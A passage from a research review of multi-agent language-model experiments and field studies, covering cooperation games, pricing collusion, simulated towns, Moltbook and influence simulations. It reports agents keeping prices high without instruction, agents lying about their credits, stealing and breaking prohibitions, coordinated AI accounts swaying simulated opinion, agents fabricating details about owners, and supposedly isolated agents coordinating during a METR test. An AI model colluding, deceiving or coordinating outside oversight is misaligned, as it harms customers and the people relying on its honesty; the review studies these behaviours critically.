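Agents can also pass strategies on to later agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), every agent starts with 10 units of a resource, and agents meet in random pairs. One agent in each pair can give up some units, and the other receives double that amount. Everyone ends up with more if everyone gives, but each agent would do best by receiving and never giving. Donors learn something about the recipient's reputation, so they can refuse to help one known for giving little.

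When a game ends, the half of the agents with the most units survives. New agents replace the others and read advice from the survivors before writing their own strategies. According to the summary in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), cooperation rose over ten generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

Two processes could explain the rise in generosity among Claude agents. It may be evolution, in which successful strategies spread because their owners survive, or the model may write a slightly more generous strategy each time it reads advice, no matter who gave it. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule out the second. One way to check is to pick the survivors at random and see whether generosity still grows. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes a condition without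 selection for this reason. Until someone does the same for the donation game, its results show that the three models develop differently but not that selection is responsible.

### High prices without an agreement

Cooperation between agents can also harm everyone else. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language-model agents set prices for competing firms in simulated markets. They quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude.

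A hypothetical market shows how this can happen without the sellers communicating. Two shops sell the same product, which costs them 6 dollars a unit, and 100 customers buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge 10 dollars, they split the customers and each make a profit of 200 dollars. A shop that cuts its price to 9 takes all the customers and makes 300, but once its rival matches the cut, each makes only 150. Further cuts push their profits towards zero. A shop that expects its rival to respond will therefore leave its price at 10. Fish and colleagues found that the agents' concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

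*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts earlier work by economists in which simpler programs learned to set prices by trial and error and also ended up charging above the competitive level in simulated markets. A language model doesn't need this training in a particular market, so a shop could start using one right away.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) finds a different form of collusion, in which the agents divide the market between them. Each simulated firm sells several products and decides how much of each to supply, and the total supply of a product determines its price. If one firm withdraws from coffee and the other from tea, each can restrict supply of its own product and keep the price high. A firm that makes tea more cheaply would sell more of it in a competitive market too, so specialisation alone doesn't show collusion. The evidence for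 collusion is that the agents divided the market differently from how competing firms would.

These experiments are strong evidence that language models can keep prices high without being told to. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in real markets, where new sellers can enter and customers can go elsewhere. Fish and colleagues also found that apparently innocent phrases in the prompt substantially changed how far prices rose, so a real shop's prices would depend on wording its owner might never think about.

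### Five towns

The start-up Emergence had published a study of five worlds before the seven that Bloomberg reported on. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in each of five copies of a town with more than 40 locations. The agents had jobs such as engineer or mediator, lost energy over time, and could die by running out of it or by a vote. They could pass laws with 70 percent approval. They had more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, stealing and arson, though their instructions prohibited all three. In each of four towns, all the agents ran on a single model, and the fifth town used a mix of those models.

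The table shows the situation after 15 days. The crime figures come from Emergence AI's first report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the deception figures come from the later paper.

| Model | Agents alive | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |
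| All four | 3 | 352 | 12 |

Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as a largely stable democratic society with zero crime. This description is accurate but incomplete. The town's agents voted yes 98 percent of the time, which Akkil and colleagues class as rubber-stamping. The town also had the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent said it had no credits left and begged for one when the town's accounts showed that it had some. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but failed to do what they needed to survive.

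Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times", without giving the number, and presented results from one run per town that they considered representative. They report that the general course of events was the same each time, while the figures varied. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. If an outcome has probability p, it will occur in all of n runs with probability pⁿ. At the usual 95 percent level, one run that ends in collapse therefore rules out only probabilities of collapse below 5 percent. Three such runs would rule out probabilities below 37 percent, and five would rule out those below 55 percent.

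A single run can show that a town of Grok agents is able to destroy itself in four days, but not that it usually will. It is even weaker evidence about averages, such as whether Gemini towns have 683 crimes or 300. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about which model is better. The models also weren't equally matched, since three were fast or small versions sold at a low price, while Claude Sonnet ranks above Haiku, Anthropic's smallest line.

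The company's most striking claim is that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. Its first report suggests from this that safe agents can learn bad habits from others. According to the later paper, the two Claude agents in that town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent, which is thin evidence that safe agents in general pick up such habits.

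Grok agents showed a larger change in the opposite direction, breaking the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. But this compares ten agents in a town that lasted four days with three agents in another, so it is suggestive at best. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town together committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper counts, while the third committed three. The paper doesn't explain why its total is 237 when the first report gives 352.

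In the mixed town, an agent called Mira also cast the deciding vote for its own removal. A single vote of this kind is weak evidence of what such an agent generally prefers, since one sentence moved Rehm's agents from 2.5 to 91 percent on the same question.

To count deceptions, Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible cases, then checked each one against the town's records. In the mixed town, they confirmed only 12 of the 28 flagged cases. The model had, for example, marked truthful reports of theft as lies. The other studies that rely on language models to classify behaviour may contain similar errors.

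### Does testing one agent predict the group?

Lee and colleagues conclude from results like the naming game that researchers can't reliably infer collective behaviour from individual agents alone. GovSim provides some evidence against a strong version of this claim. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 problems in which it decided alone how much to harvest. Each model's share of sustainable answers explained 92 percent of the differences between models in how long their groups survived. The test of single agents thus ranked the models well, although the fit depends heavily on the few models that lasted more than two months.

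The same test would have badly underestimated the best groups. No model deciding alone chose sustainably more than 30 percent of the time, but groups of GPT-4o agents lasted the full year in more than half their runs. Piatti and colleagues attribute this to the agents' discussions, in which they usually agreed on limits the lake could sustain.

How well individual tests work therefore depends on what they include. Agents showed the preference for M when they were tested with two remembered meetings, but not with an empty memory. Agents that answered Rehm's ballots separately reproduced the voting pattern. In both cases, though, the researchers knew which situations to test because they had first seen what groups did. A lone seller has nobody to collude with, so an individual test can't show collusion itself. It can still show how an agent would respond to a rival's price, but the researcher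 has to guess which prices the rival would set.

Every experiment that compared models also found large differences between them, though not a consistent ranking of companies. Claude agents did well in the donation game, in the towns and among the extremists, but Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet emptied GovSim's resources almost immediately. In the naming game, the most and least easily swayed groups ran on successive generations of Llama, so a company that upgrades the model behind its agents can't rely on results from the old model.

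Most of these groups also ran on a single model, but deployed AI agents will often meet agents from other companies. Only the Energy Society and Emergence's fifth town mixed models, and neither tried enough combinations to show how one model's agents affect another's.

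## Do AI agents on real networks behave as in the experiments?

Since January 2026, researchers have been able to compare these experiments with AI agents that act in public. Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a discussion site that works like Reddit but officially admits only AI agents. The agents post, comment and vote in topical forums called submolts, while people watch. The site became famous within days, when agents appeared to found a religion and publish manifestos against humanity. Meta agreed to buy it in March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

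### How an agent comes to post

Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes how they usually operate. The owner writes a file that gives the agent a personality and interests. Moltbook supplies another file that explains how to use the site and suggests topics, such as something the agent helped its owner with that day. At intervals of four hours or more, the agent becomes active, reads what is on the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. The owner can also tell it to post at any time.

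Estimates of Moltbook's population vary because researchers and companies have counted different things. Moltbook reported over 1.5 million registered agents within weeks of its launch, and in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) report about 2.6 million. But the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million, an average of 88 agents each. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by early October. The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%.

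Most of the figures below come from these three studies and *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026). All four data sets begin with the launch.

| Study | Data up to | Posts | Comments | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | 6 October | 4,189,979 | 19,617,496 | 184,909 |
| *Attraction, Not Adaptation* | 6 May | 3,105,136 | 1,691,560 | 179,062 |
| *The Moltbook Illusion* | 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | 55,932 |
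| *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* | 8 February | 290,251 | 1,836,711 | 38,830 that wrote posts |

The comment counts are inconsistent. The data set that runs to May has fewer comments than the one that stops on 8 February, and *The Moltbook Illusion* includes only 11.6 percent of the comments from the two weeks it covers. Findings about conversations are therefore less reliable than findings about posts.

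### What resembles a human forum

Activity on Moltbook broadly resembles activity on human social networks. De Marzo and colleagues applied methods from earlier studies of Reddit and Twitter and found that a few posts attract huge discussions while most attract very little. Interest in a post also fades much as it does on human platforms. The percentage by which a post's comments grow in half an hour is about 17 times smaller when the post is ten hours old than when it is one hour old, compared with about ten times smaller on Twitter.

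These similarities are weak evidence that agents behave like people, because a site that shows new and popular posts first would probably produce much of the same pattern whether its users were people or agents.

On Reddit, a post with 100 times as many comments as another gets about 100 times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about 38 times as many. Upvotes on Moltbook grow in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes, the author's standing, the post's age or contentious content could explain this, but none did, and they leave the cause open. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which a tenth of the posts received 96.64 percent of the upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human systems.

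As discussions on Moltbook grow, they branch more, but their reply chains don't get longer. In threads with 25 to 99 comments, the longest chain is typically three comments, regardless of the thread's size. This analysis leaves out larger threads, which contain about 62 percent of all comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that only about 1 percent of links from one agent to another were reciprocated, compared with 20 to 30 percent in human networks. Missing comments exaggerate this difference, because a link counts as reciprocated only if the data include comments in both directions.

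### Do the agents influence one another?

A site can look sociable even if its members have no effect on each other. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that many agents may be reacting to the same prominent posts without engaging with one another.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* tests this by using embeddings to compare the meaning of posts. One test takes an agent's posts ten at a time and checks whether the next ten are closer in meaning to the three highest-scoring posts of those ten than to the three lowest-scoring. They were not, and randomly shuffling the scores gave almost the same result. Another test compares the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the agent's posts moved no closer in meaning to the one it had commented on.

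The leading accounts changed from day to day, so no agent stayed influential for long. The researchers published 45 posts asking others to name influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

This is reasonable evidence that agents copied each other very little in the first two weeks, but the test of whether votes influenced them was weak. In the data that run to May, the median post has a score of zero, so an agent's best and worst posts may often have received almost the same votes. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work that found the opposite, that agents shift towards the kind of content that gets upvotes. However, *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) mentions another explanation for apparent influence, which is that agents posting at the same time may be responding to the same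 events.

Over a longer period, some forums did develop their own language. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* examines 42 forums over about 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and significantly less alike in eight, while the difference between the forums' vocabularies grew by about a third. Yet agents that stayed a long time did not change how they wrote. According to the paper, the forums diverged because newcomers' writing already suited the forum they joined, and because agents that fitted in stayed active longer.

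Both parts of this explanation are open to doubt. The researchers compared each newcomer's first post with its own forum and with another forum picked at random. A post about cryptocurrency will fit a cryptocurrency forum better than a random one, whoever writes it. An agent may also have adapted to the forum by reading it just before its first post, which this comparison can't detect. The pattern in which agents stayed active may partly reflect which ones people found worth keeping, because an agent stops posting when its owner switches it off.

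### How much people write or steer

*When Agents Talk* (2026) stresses that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules. An agent instructed to preach a new religion can do so every four hours without further help. People can also intervene directly, and in the site's first days a security flaw let them post as any agent.

*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to detect direct intervention from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts by hand should not. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation:

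```
                            standard deviation of the gaps between posts
coefficient of variation =  --------------------------------------------
                                    average gap between posts
```

An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1. Li classifies agents that score below 0.5 as autonomous and those that score above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. The remaining 82 percent of all agents had posted too rarely to classify.

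These shares are less certain than they look, because an agent can post irregularly without human influence. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts with the same probability each time will score below 0.5 only if that probability is above 75 percent. The site was also offline for about 44 hours after the discovery of the security flaw. An agent that posted every four hours apart from that gap would score about 1.5 over 20 intervals, and would count as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the gap.

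Li checks the method mainly by looking at which agents returned after the outage, when owners had to reconnect them by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7 percent of those that returned in the first six hours, which fits the idea that people were operating them. But the paper also reports many regular posters in the days after the restart. It explains this by saying that they needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the claim that owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

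The paper also traces six themes that made Moltbook famous back to the first agent that posted about each. Claims of consciousness, the religion and the promotion of cryptocurrency began with irregular posters. Posts hostile to humanity began with an agent in the ambiguous range, and their share fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent after the outage. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions. None of the four originators that Li could classify by timing was a regular poster, but only 15 percent of all classifiable agents were, so four agents picked at random would include no regular posters about half the time. The fall in hostile posts is better evidence of human involvement, though a passing fad could also explain it.

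The evidence of human control is much stronger for spam. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in Li's main comment data, almost all of them on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a common script. Two of the accounts also wrote 18 percent of the comments in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. Averages over all comments from those weeks therefore partly describe a spam campaign.

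People may also account for some of the site's variety. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) links the more original agents to how their users configured and steered them. It adds that Moltbook doesn't record whether a person drafted or edited a post, so the study could not fully separate human input from the model's characteristics.

### A village with 239 agents

The other main source of field data is Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, where several hundred people stayed for up to four weeks in June 2026. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* is the organisers' own account. Participants used 239 personal agents, each serving a known person. The agents could read the village calendar, book events and negotiate introductions with other people's agents.

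Participants told their agents about 505 wishes, which ranged from finding a cofounder to finding a new home for an 85-pound dog. The matching system identified 9,688 possible connections. Agents then negotiated on their owners' behalf, and 82 percent of the negotiations ended within two exchanges. The system suggested 572 connections to the people involved, and both people accepted in 147 cases, about a quarter.

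Acceptance means the two people began to chat. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese press article, reports these chats as 147 meetings in person, which the organisers don't claim. The organisers' account doesn't estimate how many of these people would have met anyway in a village with shared meals and a full programme of talks.

A forum built for the agents received 469 posts, and the agents used it to work on a constitution. In a separate project, 82 AI personas representing villagers divided 10,000 dollars among proposals that included a sauna and a study of trauma imaging. One owner said their persona had voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote. The owners did not confirm the final allocation, so the organisers can't say how well it reflected what people wanted.

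Some agents invented details about their owners or credited their owners with ideas the owners had never had. One early tester received a personal summary and did not know where its information came from. Huxiu also reports that on 13 June, two names that seemed to belong to different agents in a forum discussion turned out to share one account. Five days later, an agent proposed packaging and selling the forum's discussions, and other agents objected. The organisers' account mentions neither episode.

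Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) published predictions that bear directly on the laboratory experiments. The organisers expected agents to develop local conventions within a week, start bargaining, and in some cases collude or manipulate decisions. The later account reports 11,593 negotiation sessions between agents over introductions, but no measurements of local conventions, collusion or manipulation. It calls the month an initial field test and proposes that the next one compare activities led by people, by agents with human approval, and by a mixture.

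### Comparing the field with the experiments

| Experimental finding | Nearest field evidence | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents settle on shared conventions | Forums on Moltbook develop distinct vocabularies | Similar outcome, apparently by a different process |
| A few stubborn agents change a group's convention or opinions | Four accounts flood Moltbook with comments | No evidence that other agents changed |
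| Agents use up a shared resource | Agents in the village exhaust their shared credits | Loose, since the account doesn't say what the agents knew about the supply |
| Agents propose laws and vote on them | Agents in the village work on a constitution | Loose, since the software in the experiment enforced the laws |
| Agents pick items near the top of a feed | 86 percent of first contacts on Moltbook come through new posts with few votes | Plausible, but spam accounts also targeted such posts |
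| Sellers keep prices high without an agreement | None in these studies | No counterpart |

Agents have also coordinated without permission when they were not in an experiment on cooperation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that many supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together during a test.

Real networks differ most sharply from the experiments in how agents adopt conventions. In the naming game, agents changed their choices after a few meetings, while long-standing agents on Moltbook hardly changed. But the game's program shows each agent its last five meetings and rewards it for matching its partner. Moltbook's agents receive few votes, and it is unclear how much they remember. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* describes them as apparently lacking a memory of their own past, while *When Agents Talk* lists a memory file among the files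 that guide them. An agent can't respond to earlier votes if its prompt doesn't contain them. The Moltbook data therefore suggest that the experiment's result depends on memory and rewards that an open forum may not provide, but they don't refute it.

Human involvement can distort the comparison. One person with several accounts can make agents appear to coordinate, and owners who steer their agents in different directions can hide a tendency to converge. Experimenters know every prompt they give, whereas outsiders can't see how much Moltbook's users control their agents.

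Researchers could avoid part of this problem by experimenting on the site itself. For example, they could upvote randomly chosen posts and see whether the agents that wrote them write more posts of the same kind. Because the votes would be random, differences between owners would not bias the comparison. An owner who noticed the votes might still change the agent's instructions, so researchers would also need some agents whose instructions they controlled.

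## What do simulations of AI systems among people show?

Many of the risks that concern AI safety researchers involve AI systems acting among people, for example by posting in their forums, advising them or working for their companies. If a simulation misrepresents either the people or the AI systems, the error can look like a finding about how they affect each other. Starting with a simulation that contains only people makes it easier to see what AI systems add.

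### A platform with only simulated people

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested whether changes to a social media platform could make its political debate less divided. Such changes are hard to study on real platforms because browser add-ons are expensive to develop and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access (*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, 2026).

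The simulation has 500 users with personas based on respondents to the American National Election Study. At each of 10,000 steps, the program picks a user, who may write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, makes these decisions. Each user sees ten posts, five from accounts they follow and five popular ones from accounts they don't follow.

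Larooij and Törnberg measure the division between parties with the E–I index:

```
             follows across party lines − follows within a party
E–I index =  ---------------------------------------------------
                               all follows
```

The average over five runs was −0.84, which means only about 8 percent of follows crossed party lines. The most popular tenth of users had 75 to 80 percent of all followers. Users with more extreme views were slightly more popular, but this explained only about 1 percent of the variation in follower numbers.

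The paper concludes that these problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. However, the basic platform has a simple one, which chooses half of each feed by popularity. The best test of the claim is the intervention that shows strangers' posts in chronological order instead. This greatly reduced the concentration of attention but left the party divide in place, so in this model the ranking caused much of the concentration but not the divide.

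| Intervention | Followers of the most popular user | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Extreme views and popularity became more closely linked |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | No measurable effect on the party divide |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | Extreme users lost much of their advantage, but attention became slightly more unequal overall |
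| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies when users decide whom to follow | 192 | Little change |

Favouring empathy and reasoning also raised the share of follows across party lines from about 8 to 13 percent. One of the five runs without any intervention reached 13 percent too, so confirming this improvement would take more runs.

Larooij and Törnberg treat the effects as upper limits because they made the interventions stronger than a real platform would accept. This reasoning holds only if the agents respond to a new feed as people would. Language models tend to exaggerate the differences between Democrats and Republicans, so a simulated partisan may ignore an opposing post that would interest a real partisan. In that case, the real benefit of showing people such posts could be larger than the simulated one.

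The model may also be reproducing echo chambers from its training text. The paper mentions the risk of embedded bias and reports similar patterns with two other models, but those models were probably trained on much of the same material. A better check would be to replace the parties with invented groups that disagree about unfamiliar issues. This objection applies less to the chronological feed's effect on attention, because that effect depends heavily on which posts the program shows.

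Larooij and Törnberg used real survey data to create the personas, but compared the outcome with real platforms only broadly. They call their findings a starting point for further research.

### AI accounts in a debate

In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI accounts could change people's opinions on a simulated forum. In their main experiment, 200 agents represented people, with starting opinions and a readiness to change them based on the histories of real Reddit users. Another 80 represented coordinated AI accounts that always argued against the initial majority. The table shows the share of simulated people who held the AI accounts' view after 50 rounds.

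| Topic | View of the AI accounts | Share without AI accounts | Share with AI accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2.0% | 35.2% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8.0% | 29.5% |
| Abortion | Against | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Feminism | Against | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The comparison with a forum that had no AI accounts is a strength, since Chen and colleagues' election scenario had no such comparison for its extremists. But the paper gives no margins of error for these figures. It is also inconsistent about the effect on opinions about abortion after the AI accounts leave. One passage describes this effect as equivalent to that of accounts that stayed, while another puts it at 5.5 percentage points, less than half of the 12.5 points in the table.

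He and colleagues suggest that opinion on capitalism moved so far because the consensus was weak. Yet without AI accounts, more of the simulated people ended up in favour of capitalism (89 percent) than of feminism (80 percent). The language model's training could also explain the difference. If training makes a model unlikely to write as an opponent of feminism, the people it plays will seem impossible to persuade. Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't name the models that played the people and the AI accounts.

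Human data support parts of the simulation. He and colleagues compared the program's classification of opinions against labelled Reddit posts, and the changes in simulated opinions against the histories of real users. They had no data on how people respond to coordinated AI accounts. The experiment therefore shows that some language-model agents can change the stated opinions of other agents, but not that a human population's beliefs are "programmable".

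### A town election

*SandboxSocial*, by Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, presents a more detailed simulator for studying influence campaigns, built with Concordia. The demonstration simulates a small-town election in which agents representing the residents use a simulated version of the social network Mastodon. The residents' personas come from the posts of real Reddit users. A local newspaper account, the Storhampton Gazette, posts real headlines that a language model has altered to favour one candidate.

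The agents can also respond to pictures. A model writes a short impression of what the picture would mean to the agent's character, and the program stores it in the agent's memory. Researchers can vary the slant of the news and, at every step, ask the agents questions like those in political surveys.

The paper demonstrates the software but doesn't report whether the slanted news changed any votes. If a later experiment finds no effect, researchers will first have to check whether enough residents saw the headlines. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues had this problem with the biased news account in their 595 runs.

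Real posts and headlines make the town more realistic but don't show whether its voters respond like people. Puelma Touzel and colleagues warn against expecting the simulator to match the real world exactly, and recommend using it to explore possibilities that deserve further study. They argue that people who want to protect elections particularly need such tools, because manipulators can test their methods on the public while ethical researchers can't. This is a good reason to test defences in a simulation, but a defence that works only on simulated voters could make election officials overconfident.

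### Projecting the consequences of advice

AI systems also influence people by answering their questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tested whether a model gives safer advice after considering what might happen if someone followed it. Their simulation has no individual characters. Instead, a language model describes a chain of events and the groups of people they would affect:

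1. One model answers a user's request.
2. A projecting model lists events that could follow from the answer, then events that could follow from those. It rates how likely and how serious each one is, and how soon it might happen.
3. For the most likely and serious events, a model names groups that would be affected, such as small business owners, and describes their concerns.
4. The model that gave the advice rewrites it using these descriptions.

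Sun and colleagues also trained a model on the rewritten answers, so that it could give similar advice without the projection.

They varied the method for improving the advice and had GPT-4o judge which answers were better. The table shows how often, on three sets of test requests, GPT-4o preferred their method to a debate among several agents. The remaining cases were ties or losses.

| Model giving advice | Projecting model | AdvBench | SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
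|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored | GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 76% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 99% | 61% | 50% |

The method did least well on WildGuardMix, where long stories often disguise the harmful requests. It also made the model better at recognising the danger in a new set of 100 requests that sound harmless but could lead to harm. Human annotators checked the labels in this set, starting from a language model's account of the possible consequences.

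These results measure the quality of the advice, as judged by GPT-4o, not the accuracy of the projections. Sun and colleagues found errors in the projected events, and 72 percent of those errors were causal inconsistencies. A flawed projection can still be useful if thinking about a lawsuit makes the model more careful. The simulated graduation ceremony similarly helped emergency planners, though it may not have predicted how the crowd would behave.

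The only comparison with real events was the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Sun and colleagues described a plan for car software that would detect an emissions test and adjust the engine, but left out names and dates. The projection included an official investigation and public outcry, both of which really happened. However, the scandal is so well known, and the plan so distinctive, that the model could easily have recognised it. The case is therefore little evidence that the method can predict harms without a precedent.

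### Insurance against AI failures

In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which 300 companies decide whether to use AI tools that sometimes fail. Other agents represented AI suppliers and insurers. They varied whether insurance against AI failures was available and measured how many companies adopted AI, how many went bankrupt and how much capital remained.

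Unusually, the failures are real mistakes by an AI system. An agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as drafting emails and cleaning up files, and ordinary software checked its work. However, the researchers chose the formula that converts the mistakes into financial losses.

After 300 simulated days, 84.4 percent of companies used AI in the market with insurance, compared with 75.0 percent in the market without it. Bankruptcies averaged 1.3 with insurance and 4.3 without it. The experiment had only three pairs of runs, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 9.4-point difference in adoption is wide, from about 0.1 to 18.7 points.

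Part of this difference comes from the program's rules. Qwen3-8B rates how ready a company is to adopt AI, but the company can adopt it only if the score exceeds a threshold that the program calculates. Insurance lowers the threshold. Without insurance, neighbouring companies' use of AI also counts for 20 percent less, which makes adoption harder. The researchers have therefore built in some of the effect they set out to study, as in the fake-news simulation where agents were prompted to show confirmation bias. Running the market again without these rules would show how much of the effect remains.

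Yuan and colleagues also replaced the language model's decisions with fixed rules. In the insured market, 75.8 percent of these rule-based companies adopted AI, nearly 9 percentage points fewer than with the language model. Switching to fixed rules therefore changed adoption almost as much as insurance did. They report no uninsured market with rule-based companies, so it is unclear whether insurance would have increased adoption among those companies too.

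The main result has not been tested against data on how real companies respond to AI insurance. The paper instead compares the simulation with more general patterns, such as the S-shaped curve that often describes the spread of new technology. One of its checks confirms that companies saw only three suppliers at a time, which the program guarantees. The closest human evidence it cites is a field experiment in Ghana, where insurance against bad rainfall led farmers to invest more in risky production. That experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

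Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation also omits shocks that make many companies' AI tools fail together. In a real market, a faulty update to one widely used model could produce hundreds of claims on the same day and exhaust the insurers' capital. The study therefore can't show whether insurance would withstand such a failure.

### Companions over weeks and months

Some people talk for months or years to companion AIs, which are chatbots that act as friends or confidants. In 2021, a man told his Replika companion that he planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, and the companion called the plan very wise. A short test conversation might reveal such a reply, but not how a companion gradually affects someone's habits or opinions.

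Researchers could run a longer test in a simulated town like Smallville. The AI companion would talk for several simulated weeks with a resident who also had a home, money and other relationships. Researchers could vary the companion's model and the resident's circumstances, for example by giving the resident an eating disorder or extreme political views. They would count the companion's harmful replies and track changes in the resident's opinions and behaviour. This test is only a proposal, so there are no results to compare with human data.

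The AI companion's replies would be more informative than the simulated resident's reactions. If a commercial companion praises a dangerous diet, that is a real failure of the product even though the user is simulated. But whether the resident then stops eating depends on how the language model playing the resident portrays someone with an eating disorder.

Companions also tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. A resident played by an assistant model is likely to be agreeable as well. The two could encourage each other in a harmful plan that a real person would soon drop, or the resident could follow sensible advice that a real person would resist.

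### Comparing simulated users with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares how 31 language-model users and 451 people interacted with the same AI customer-service agent on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, and many of them rated the agent more favourably than people did.

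Simulated users can make an AI agent look better or worse than it would with real users. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users overestimated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Researchers therefore can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

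Assistant training seems to be a major cause. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), assistant models told to play users slipped back into the assistant's role in 20 to 60 percent of conversations, and larger models were not consistently better. Models trained specifically to play users kept to their purpose more reliably. Even so, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) says that prompting a language model to play the user is the most widely used method, because it is simple and needs no human data.

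*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) lists the two common remedies as richer personas and training on records of real users, but neither guarantees that simulated people will respond realistically to a particular AI system.

### When one model plays both roles

An AI adviser can seem more persuasive than it is if the same model also plays the person it advises. For example, if the adviser wrongly claims that a medicine is safe during pregnancy, the simulated patient may accept the claim because the model playing the patient makes the same mistake. In Yuan and colleagues' market, Qwen3-8B makes the companies' decisions, conducts both sides of their negotiations and runs the AI tool that fails, so the model's tendencies could affect several parts of the result.

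Using different models for the adviser and the user doesn't settle the matter by itself, because if persuasion falls, the new adviser may be less convincing or the new user more sceptical. A researcher can separate these explanations by trying every model in each role. The invented numbers below give the percentage of simulated users who change their minds.

| | Adviser runs on A | Adviser runs on B | Adviser runs on C |
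|---|---|---|---|
| User runs on A | **70** | 50 | 45 |
| User runs on B | 45 | **55** | 35 |
| User runs on C | 35 | 30 | **40** |

Model A is the most persuasive adviser and also the most easily persuaded user. The bold figures, where both roles use the same model, average 55 percent, and the other six average 40 percent. Each model appears equally often in each role within both averages, so differences in general persuasiveness or gullibility cancel out:

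```
same-model effect = average of same-model pairs − average of mixed pairs

                  = 55 − 40  =  15 percentage points
```

A researcher who tested only model A in both roles would report 70 percent and could not detect the 15 points. Looking at individual pairs could also mislead, since C persuades itself less often than B persuades A.

Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to project the consequences of its own advice and of Wizard-Vicuna's advice. They didn't use Wizard-Vicuna to project consequences, so their published results cover only two of the four possible combinations of adviser and projector. These two combinations differ both in which model gives the advice and in whether the same model fills both roles. Separating the effects of these differences requires results from all four combinations.

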